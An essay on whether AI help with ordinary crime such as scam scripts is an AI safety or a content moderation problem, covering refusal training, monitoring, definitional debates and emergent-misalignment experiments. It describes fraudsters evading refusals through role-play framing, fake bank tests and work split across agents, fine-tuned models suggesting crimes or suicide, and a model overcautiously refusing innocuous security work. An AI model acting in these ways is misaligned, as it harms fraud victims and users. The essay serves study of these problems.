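# Is Help with Ordinary Crime an AI Safety Problem or a Content Moderation Problem?

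## Two meanings of "safety" and the communities behind them

Ordinary crime assistance is help from a language model with everyday offences such as fraud, theft, stalking or drug dealing. In a typical case, a user asks a chatbot for a phone script that would trick an elderly person into sending money. The loss can ruin the victim, but police and banks deal with this kind of harm every day, unlike the harm from mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Ordinary crime assistance is also a case of misuse, meaning harm that a person does on purpose with the help of an AI system.

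People who work on AI disagree about which field should handle AI help with ordinary crime. Some treat it as content moderation, the long-standing work of online platforms in deciding which content to allow and enforcing those decisions. Others consider any serious harm from an AI system a matter of AI safety. They disagree partly because two groups of professionals used the word "safety" for different work before both became responsible for chatbots.

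### What happens to the request inside a company

The first barrier to the request is a written rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids using the company's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The entry directly above it is academic dishonesty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the scam script twice, under fraud and scams and under practices that exploit people because of their age.

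Rules alone don't stop anyone, so developers also train models to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's policy staff work with the engineers who fine-tune Claude so that it learns to decline help with harmful illegal activity and to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. Alex Stamos's *AI Safety Part I* (2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, explains one common technique. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give responses that the second model scores highly.

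Training sometimes fails, so Anthropic also uses automated monitoring. It runs classifiers, which are versions of Claude set up to detect particular violations during a conversation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. Staff also study summaries of many conversations together, because some schemes look harmless when each message is read alone.

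The company can then act against the account, with measures ranging from a warning to termination. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but that figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it is not a count of criminals. OpenAI has given more detail about fraud. Its *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) begin with romance scams.

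The rules, automated detection and bans would look familiar to someone who ran a social network ten years ago. Refusal training would be unfamiliar because it comes from people who were working on a different problem.

### Two histories

The older of the two traditions is trust and safety. David Sullivan directs an industry body called the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership. In a podcast conversation, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer's *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (2025), he defined trust and safety as the job of handling "unwanted content and behavior" in online services. Sullivan traces it to the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s. Any service that lets people post will attract some harmful or illegal material, and somebody has to deal with it. Content moderation is the best-known part of the job. Trust and safety teams also investigate networks of abusers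 and design products to make abuse harder, for instance by limiting how many strangers a new account can contact.

Fraud is an established concern in this tradition. For workshops with 43 trust and safety experts, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, chose five domains that the field's literature treats as priorities: scams, child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, and violent extremism.

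AI safety has different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into a technical research agenda. One of its topics is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. In this account, the danger comes from the system itself, and criminals have little part in it.

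The central term of this tradition is alignment. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, deliberately defined it narrowly: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". For a commercial chatbot, the natural operator is the company that builds it, and Stamos likewise defines alignment by the goals that designers intend. In this sense, alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want.

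Whether a chatbot that eagerly writes a scam script is aligned depends on who counts as the operator, H, because it is doing what the fraudster wants and what its developer has forbidden. Even if H is the developer, the script does not prove misalignment. Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. A model that mistook the request for a scene in a play may have been trying to follow the developer's rules. Alignment therefore covers only some failures to refuse, and Christiano points out that his definition is narrower than several others.

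The two traditions met when chatbots reached the public at the end of 2022. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI team recalls facing fifteen years' worth of moderation decisions at once. Some of the old methods did not carry over. Moderators on a social network judge users' posts, and they can often find the bad ones without reading closely, by looking at how quickly and in what pattern accounts reshare them. A conversation between one person and a chatbot has no resharing to measure, and there is no post to take down because the model writes the reply on the spot. Companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but they rely much more on examining the text itself and on how the developer trained the model. The former Meta employee thinks training deserves most of the investment.

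Moderators then needed the people who train models, and those trainers now had many users, a few of them criminals. Team names have changed accordingly. An older version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names a "Trust and Safety Team" to enforce it, and the current version gives nearly the same task to a "Safeguards Team".

### The dispute over the name

By early 2024, people were using "AI safety" to refer to concerns about human extinction, biased lending and the ethnic mix of figures in generated pictures. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Reed Albergotti (2024) asked several of the people involved whether one term should cover all of these.

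Yudkowsky thought that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI systems to lend fairly are different projects, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, gave similar advice: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." By that rule, people should call the scam script a fraud problem. Neither of them told Albergotti that fraud was unimportant. Yudkowsky did guess, though, that researchers on AI bias wanted to broaden every term for anti-extinction work in order to end that work.

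Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the opposite history. According to Nelson, academic researchers and then the trust and safety teams of technology companies did the foundational work on safe algorithmic systems, and they always understood safety broadly. In this account, the British government's AI Safety Institute later narrowed the meaning by concentrating on technical questions about future advanced systems. As evidence of the American approach, Nelson cited a speech by the Vice President in the autumn of 2023, which covered concerns ranging from young people's mental health to "consumer fraud issues impacting seniors", a problem very close to the scam script.

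Nelson seems right about the work people were doing but less convincing about what they called it. Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" to refer to largely theoretical catastrophes, while specialists in bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Trust and safety teams were protecting people from fraud all along, but few of them would have called it AI safety. The appeal to stated policy is also out of date, since President Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025. In any case, the history of a term cannot settle how people should use it now.

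This dispute has produced two conceptions of AI safety. Under the catastrophic conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This goes further than Yudkowsky and Aguirre did in the article, because it also gives the word "safety" to one side. Under the broad conception, AI safety covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

### Where fraud sits between the camps

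The best-known division in the field is between AI safety in the catastrophic sense and AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Olle Häggström (2024) describes the ethics side as concerned with issues in present-day technology, including bias and social justice, deepfakes and misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, and energy use. The safety side concentrates on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control.

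Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two groups are by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They selected the papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, using keywords and then a language model. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. But the groups overlap more than those figures suggest. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

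A scam script fits neither camp well, because nobody has lost control of an AI system and no biased algorithm has denied anyone a loan. Roytburg and Miller's method shows the difficulty. They had no third category, so a paper on chatbots and fraud could enter their sample only by matching a keyword for safety or for ethics.

Stamos's lecture divides AI safety problems by who or what causes the harm. The AI system itself causes it in the existential case, and causes it unintentionally in accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Widespread adoption causes mass job losses. The remaining category, which Stamos labels "Misuse / Trust & Safety", covers harm caused by "a human using AI as a tool", such as deepfake fraud. Ordinary crime falls between the two research communities, but trust and safety professionals have dealt with it for decades, though they may lack a strong influence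 on decisions about the models. Sullivan believes AI companies have three groups, working on catastrophic risk, responsible AI (the corporate descendant of AI ethics) and trust and safety, and that they do not talk to each other enough. This is an outsider's impression, and Anthropic's account of policy staff and fine-tuning engineers working together suggests otherwise, although a company's description of itself is not neutral evidence.

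### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Much of the bad feeling between the camps is about attention. Critics on the ethics side argue that warnings about extinction draw talent, money and public concern away from people whom AI is already hurting. If they are right, victims of AI-assisted fraud also have reason to worry about defining safety as the prevention of catastrophe.

Häggström, who admits to leaning towards the safety side, points out that this assumes a fixed amount of attention. Alarm about one danger could also increase interest in AI's effects generally, including those the neighbouring field studies. Häggström cites two early studies from 2023 that suggest this. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after that spring's open letters on extinction risk, though there were many other possible causes. Friedrich found in an experiment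 that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems.

The largest test came later, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short lead texts on one topic, either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the second and third experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

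Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18, and in the third the rise was smaller and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of significance after correction (P = 0.051) and did not reappear in the third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

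In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk seriously, read the finding as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That reading is too strong, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought after reading a handful of headlines, and a ministry or a laboratory can move its money even while people's worries hold steady. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also discuss harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but not fraud.

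### What the label can change

The name is most likely to matter in institutions. Albergotti argued that no single agency or profession can handle every effect of AI, and compared a catch-all safety body to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to police discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Whether an "AI safety" budget covers fraud prevention depends on which meaning its holder has in mind. Reporting lines can also shift. Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its trust and safety team.

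Legal duties differ too. In February 2026 Anthropic published an *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) under the European Union's law on how online services handle illegal content, so a developer of advanced AI is already subject to content moderation law for some of its services. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish for the most severe risks of their most advanced models, are instead based on capability thresholds.

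Public trust may be the most fragile of these. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Semafor of a worry that a wide definition of AI safety would mix political matters such as content moderation with unpolitical ones such as bioweapons, until conservatives heard "AI safety" as "woke AI". Fraud against pensioners is an unlikely culture-war issue, and Nelson listed it among the concerns with some support in both parties. But people who see a chatbot's refusals as politics, or as brand safety that protects the company's reputation more than the public, may also distrust its refusal to write a scam script.

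## The case for treating crime assistance as content moderation

People who want to keep crime assistance out of AI safety argue that companies restrict their models mainly to protect themselves, that alignment research solves a different problem, and that a model is a poor place to stop a crime. They rarely claim that fraud is harmless. The first two arguments come largely from writers who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and the third comes from two computer scientists who consider that danger speculative. Someone can therefore accept one argument and reject the others.

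### Motive and reputation

The charge that companies act out of self-interest is older than ChatGPT. By September 2022, users of new AI models already knew the experience of typing a fairly innocent request and getting a notice that the company had left out sensitive results and might suspend their account. Yitz (2022) complained about this in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, posted that month on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about existential risk publish.

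Yitz suspects that the company mainly wants to avoid liability. The company released a capable model and published enough detail for others to copy it, which in effect releases the harmful capability too, within a few months at most. But somebody else will build the unrestricted copy and take the blame. Yitz argues that a company would not release the model at all if it truly expected serious danger.

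In the post, Yitz worries mainly about the reputation of people who work on existential risk. Yitz argues that the more often companies present such restrictions as AI safety, the more readily the public will dismiss the whole field, and that potential allies in the open-source movement will stay away. Yitz wants companies to admit when a restriction exists to prevent lawsuits, and researchers to use separate terms for separate kinds of safety work. The evidence for the reputational damage was thin, consisting of a few tweets Yitz had found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". A commenter, ChristianKl, pointed out that none had reached a thousand likes.

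The argument is weakest on ordinary crime. Yitz's examples are swear words, gore and recognisable faces, and a footnote makes an exception for "blatantly illegal" material such as child pornography, which most people accept blocking. A script for cheating pensioners surely falls under that exception.

ChristianKl also replied that a deepfake can hurt someone other than the user or the company, and that OpenAI may want to prevent that for reasons beyond its own liability. Fraud can likewise hurt people who have never used a chatbot. A company's motive is also less decisive than Yitz suggests. Liability law exists partly to make companies consider people who are not their customers, so a rule written for fear of lawsuits can still protect someone's pension.

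Yitz also posted *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that models without any such restrictions are too open to abuse. People had, for example, tricked a GPT-3 bot into making violent threats. The reader also doubted that filters had caused the confusion over "safety", since the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is about much more than filters. Yitz answered that regulation is sometimes necessary and that the post criticised how companies restrict models more than the fact that they do. That concession leaves the essay with little argument against models refusing to write a scam script.

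Critics now often call such restrictions "brand safety", originally an advertising term for keeping a company's ads away from unsuitable content. In a later LessWrong thread, one participant alleged, without giving details, that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred brand safety with existential safety because it gave them more influence inside the company. Someone else offered a more innocent explanation, which was that researchers cannot test long-term dangers directly, so they run small experiments on present-day models and then describe the results in terms of the long-term danger.

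Another participant thought that the trust and safety staff at AI companies mostly aren't alignment researchers, although teams worried about existential risk developed the technique of training models on human feedback. A third accepted this but guessed that companies had used most of the practical results of alignment research for restrictions anyway. All of this is hearsay, but *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), a post mainly about cyberattacks, offers firmer evidence of a political motive. In it, simeon_c admits that the safety community, the writer included, pushed hard for work against misuse partly because political circles understood it more easily.

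Other critics make the opposite accusation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes executives who presented safety as preventing catastrophe and drew attention away from more immediate concerns such as lost jobs. If a company can gain from either meaning of "safety", we cannot use its motives to decide which meaning is right. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) advise human-computer interaction researchers not to legitimise any company's framing of safety.

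These replies answer the charge about motive better than the worry about reputation. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked several models for political criticism. Some refusals came without an explanation, while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons. Each refusal that cites safety gives users a reason to take the word "safety" less seriously.

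*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly argues that when campaigners also comment on housing or foreign policy, every unrelated opinion reduces their credibility with people who do not already agree. AI-assisted fraud, however, is much harder to call unrelated. The top-rated comment on Yitz's post proposed a different remedy, which was for people who worry about extinction to find another word because online platforms already used "safety".

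### Steering a model and choosing its direction

Paul Christiano, who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, made a different argument in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It does not depend on anyone's motives. He argued that alignment research lets developers control what a model does, and that how they use that control is a separate question. If the research succeeds, one developer can allow sexual content and another can forbid it, customers can choose between the products, and legislators can set limits.

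Christiano has opinions about such rules but does not consider campaigning for them part of an alignment researcher's work. The exception is that Christiano wants developers not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. Christiano put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%.

With stakes that high, Christiano feared that if companies present extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots as the main successes of alignment, people frustrated by those chatbots could turn against alignment itself. In the discussion, one reader described what looked like an early case. After Stability AI retrained its image generator on data without sexual material, at least one person bought a machine with four high-end chips to train their own version. That person was angry about a restriction, though, and did not necessarily oppose the idea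 of steering a model.

If Christiano is right, a ban on scam scripts is a product rule, much like a rule about sexual content. But his examples of misalignment in current systems include models that help users break the law when the developer would prefer they didn't. The two positions are compatible, but only if one separates the rule from whether the model obeys it.

Suppose a developer forbids scam scripts, but a fraudster persuades its model to write one. Unless the model made an honest mistake, it was misaligned in Christiano's sense. If a different developer sells a model without restrictions and does not mind how customers use it, writing the same script is not an alignment failure, although the victim loses the same amount of money. And if the fraudster retrains an open model for fraud, the fraudster becomes the designer, and better alignment makes the crime easier.

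The script is therefore an alignment failure because the model did not follow its instructions, whether or not a crime follows. A bank's chatbot that gives out cake recipes against its instructions fails in the same way. This only partly supports the content moderation side. Deciding whether to ban scam scripts, and what to do when a novelist or a bank's fraud trainer asks for one, is policy work, but getting a model to follow the ban when a clever user tries to get around it is alignment work.

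Christiano also thinks today's failures are useful for testing methods that might later help prevent an AI takeover. A commenter on Yitz's post had heard a similar argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team, who said research on making models withhold certain outputs could produce insights for alignment.

Companies have used "alignment" more broadly than Christiano did. *Can We Make AI Alignment Framing Less Wrong* describes how Google DeepMind's public "vision for alignment" combines better training and oversight of the model with capability thresholds and monitoring around it. An outsider would struggle to tell the technical problem from the company's policies when the term covers so much, which is the confusion Christiano wanted to avoid.

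In the 2026 post, simeon_c suspects that the two jobs may even conflict, because making a model resist persistent and sophisticated attempts to extract forbidden help could leave it "paranoid" about anything close to the forbidden topic, so that it acts against honest users too. The writer had long expected such a conflict and treats a recent incident with AI agents at simeon_c's own company as the clearest example. To test the idea, simeon_c proposes measuring misaligned behaviour across a series of prompts that range from nearly about cybersecurity to obviously unrelated. The idea remains a guess until someone runs that experiment, and simeon_c offers no evidence that learning to decline scam scripts has any such effect.

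### The wrong place for the defence

Even a model that followed its developer's rules perfectly could help many criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why using the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal passwords or install malicious software. The email might use ordinary words to mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment or on a linked web page, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. A developer could therefore prevent phishing emails only by making the model refuse to write emails, including honest marketing.

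Developers who rely on refusals will miss many criminals and obstruct many innocent users. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at the points where criminals use the model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which engineers have been improving for decades.

There is recent evidence that guardrails block innocent users. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, security professionals complained online that it rejected anything loosely connected with their field. One said it refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

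Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They corrected the essay but still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because that inconveniences users much less than blocking all emails. So a refusal can be worthwhile even when the context is missing, if few honest people need what is refused.

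The scam script fits their argument less well than the phishing email does. A user who asks for a way to trick an elderly person into sending money has supplied the missing context, and few honest people need such a script. A careful fraudster would ask for something less revealing, perhaps a radio play scene in which a tearful grandson needs bail money, or the translation of a friendly message, which is as ordinary as an email about a deadline. The scam networks that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT for translation, among other things.

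Refusals therefore mostly stop people who state their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has some value, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that alignment can "create friction against casual threat actors". This friction may matter more for everyday fraud than for attacks by well-funded groups, though it is hard to know how many fraudsters would give up after a refusal.

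One can accept the argument and still call the problem AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety must be "much broader than looking at models alone". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also argues that safety should be designed into whole systems, as does *Engineering a Safer World*, a talk by a researcher who studies how people might lose control of AI. To call the problem content moderation, one also has to show that the work outside the model is the kind that moderators do.

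Preventing crime assistance is partly a content moderation problem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to detect misuse afterwards, from an account's history, than to build safety into the model. An analyst may have hundreds of requests to review, and sometimes a completed attack as evidence of what the user intended. This review is close to what trust and safety teams have long done on social networks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) also puts monitoring and access control in a separate category from changes to the model, although its subject is mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks.

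Other downstream defences belong to neither AI safety nor content moderation. Email providers filter messages, banks question unusual transfers, and police arrest suspects. A March 2026 US executive order on cyber-enabled fraud relies on law enforcement. It directs officials to prioritise prosecutions and to press foreign governments that host scam centres, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

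Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position as models have improved. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that criminals can adopt a new tool without the slow reorganisation a business needs, so the downstream defences need investment now. They prefer this to restricting what companies can release, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. *AI Security Policy* also rates guardrails as "modestly effective" on models that a company hosts and recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse. In the more recent *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks, but they still recommend specific defences against specific risks.

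The weak point of downstream defence is that its cost falls on banks, email providers and potential victims, who must adapt to a danger they did not create. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in 2024. They thought developers should morally bear some of the cost, but saw no legal way to make them do so.

AI agents make it harder to argue that the model lacks context. Suppose a fraudster tells one agent to find pensioners' phone numbers, write a script for each person, make the calls in a cloned voice and move the money abroad. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that an attack is harmful because of how the attacker combines innocent steps, and that only the attacker's code contains the information about that combination. But here the agent combines the steps itself, so its record of the task contains much of that information.

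Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a model could judge intentions well only with extensive access to users' personal data, which creates new security risks. That objection is weaker here, since the fraudster has to give the agent most of the relevant information for it to do the job. A reader of their 2024 essay pointed out that a company that advertises human-level intelligence can hardly claim that its model can't tell what a user intends.

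Refusal is thus a more promising defence against an automated fraud than against a single email. A determined fraudster can still get around it, for example by telling the agent that a bank has ordered a security test, or by dividing the work among agents on separate accounts so that each handles only an innocent-looking part. Dividing the work recreates the problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But it also takes more effort, and if all the accounts are with one company, its investigators may connect them.

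## The case for treating crime assistance as an AI safety harm

Fraud can be an AI safety problem even when refusals are a weak defence against it. People who hold this view classify a problem by the harm an AI system contributes to, regardless of who is best placed to prevent it. Alondra Nelson defended this broad conception of AI safety with a history of the field, but the most detailed defence is a philosophical one about what a definition of AI safety is for. Others make the practical argument that work on everyday harms prepares researchers for graver ones. Experiments on how models learn can partly test this claim.

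### What the definition should do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would agree with this definition if they heard it, but often talk and act as though only catastrophes counted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They want it to explain why the field's typical research projects belong together and to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

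On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models resist hostile inputs, fine-tune them (train them further) on human preferences, or study their internal workings. None of this applies only to catastrophes, so a definition of AI safety limited to them would arbitrarily exclude a lot of ordinary safety research. It would also hide causes that different harms share. For example, they argue that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of their training text.

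For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", researchers rank projects by how much harm of any kind they would prevent, and governments choose expert advisers in the same way. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", they consider only whether a project would prevent catastrophes from future systems. The second community gives low priority to some projects that would have prevented harm, and it leaves out the people who know how to carry them out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that it would probably prevent less harm overall. They reject a definition limited to engineering methods on similar grounds. This is relevant to fraud because banks and police do much of the useful work against it.

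Critics also have more practical objections to defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes. Researchers can test their ideas more easily on existing systems than on future ones. Two teams might run almost the same experiment, yet only the team that linked its results to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety, so the definition would favour people who already believed in those catastrophes. Developers could also talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation of the products they sell now.

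### From bombs and bias to fraud

Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss bias, misinformation, privacy and bomb instructions, but their argument extends easily to ordinary crime. They count terrorism that an AI system enables as a harm from AI, so a harm can fall under AI safety even when a human criminal is responsible for it. Their definition also sets no minimum severity, so helping someone cheat a pensioner should count too.

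The point about common causes fits fraud less well. A developer can try to remove instructions for making dangerous chemicals from a model's training data. But a scam script requires little more than the ability to write a warm, persuasive message, and removing that ability would ruin the product. The defenses have more in common, since developers use refusal training and monitoring against both fraud and bomb-making.

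Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow one piece of work to belong to several disciplines, so under the definition an analyst who bans a network of scammers could be doing both AI safety and content moderation. But they would put some responses to fraud mostly outside AI safety, such as getting a victim's money back, which is primarily a matter of justice for someone who has already been harmed.

### Would catastrophic risks lose priority?

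One objection to the broad conception is that work on catastrophes would have to compete with work on everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If preventing an engineered pandemic does more good than preventing fraud, the Safe Scenario's researchers will prioritize the pandemic. If it doesn't, as they suspect is true of work on catastrophic risks in general, then giving it automatic priority makes people less safe.

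This works for the Safe Scenario because Harding and Kirk-Giannini described it as a community that ranks projects by merit. A real field could adopt the broad name and still choose projects badly. Funders often like results they can count, and prevented scams are easier to count than prevented catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves remark that work on existing systems is easier to assess, so work on everyday harms would probably have an advantage in competing for money, whatever its merit.

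The comparison also gives little information about what other fields are doing. A cancer institute gives heart disease no priority, but patients are no worse off as long as someone else runs a heart institute. A narrow AI safety field could likewise leave fraud to trust and safety teams and banks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that politicians invite "AI safety" experts to advise them, and would then not hear from people who know about fraud. That is a good reason to invite fraud experts too, but they don't have to belong to the AI safety field to be invited.

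The argument also assumes that a broad label won't weaken AI safety's focus or political support, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence for this. Christiano feared that overcautious chatbots could turn people against alignment, and an attendee at a White House advisory meeting worried that political quarrels over moderation would discredit work on bioweapons. Fraud is less divisive than bias, so the political risk is probably smaller here. A broad label might even gain support, since simeon_c recalled that political circles found misuse easier to understand, and the UK's AI Security Institute already works on crime alongside graver risks. The loss of focus is harder to dismiss, because researchers who work on romance scams have less time for other problems.

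### Casper's reply to Christiano

Stephen Casper made a related case to people who worry mainly about existential risk. In a reply to Christiano's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Casper accepted that inoffensive chatbots might cause a backlash against alignment but argued that existential safety should not be separate from near-term problems. Casper's examples ranged from self-driving cars to unemployment, and the closest to ordinary crime were cybersecurity and the misuse of image and text generators.

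One of Casper's three reasons is that present harms matter in themselves, for the same reason that health or animal welfare matters. Few people on either side would disagree, but it only shows that somebody should work on fraud. Yudkowsky could accept it and still want fraud and extinction to be separate projects.

Casper also thought that joining the two kinds of work would win allies. Casper argued that the existential-risk community had made unnecessary enemies by dismissing people who work on present harms, and that this caused much more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did. Casper called this "overwhelmingly clear" but supported it mainly with recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. A commenter disagreed about which allies matter, arguing that the people building AI see many near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so existential-risk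 researchers might earn more trust by keeping their distance from those advocates. This objection is weak for fraud, because hardly anyone at an AI company will resent a colleague for opposing scams.

The remaining reason is that people can use lessons from near-term work when the stakes are higher. Casper, for example, expected that dealing with misused media generators would lead to laws that define harm and give victims a remedy, and that the resulting bureaucracy could later obstruct the release of dangerous systems. It seems plausible that lessons from fighting fraud would carry over too, since a company that has learned to connect a scammer's accounts can look for a weapon-maker's accounts in much the same way.

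The technical lessons are less certain. Some dangers of advanced AI may have no everyday counterpart, and a method for detecting that a model is hiding what it knows might do little to help a self-driving car detect pedestrians. But researchers can study a more specific question about chatbots, which is whether training a model to behave well in everyday cases also makes it behave better in more serious ones.

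### Bad behaviour can spread

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from training models to do harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the effect did not appear when they used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the answers as well as the flaws in the code.

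In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Then they asked each copy 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

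When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of the model that had been trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The user had not asked for anything illegal. A rule against helping with fraud might block those suggestions, but it would not fix the underlying fault in the model.

Wang and colleagues looked for that fault with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned copies, they became less misaligned. The narrow training seems to have moved the model towards a general type of character, which then showed in its answers on other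 subjects.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that helping a fraudster need not move a model towards the same character. If it did, every developer would have a strong reason to care about scam scripts. The experiment tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. These answers were limited to a few narrow areas, and the model showed no general malice.

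Refusal training did not reliably protect models against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the normal version. But when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. Learning to refuse may therefore help under some kinds of training, but that safety training covered many kinds of harmful request, so we can't tell from the experiment what refusing fraud contributed.

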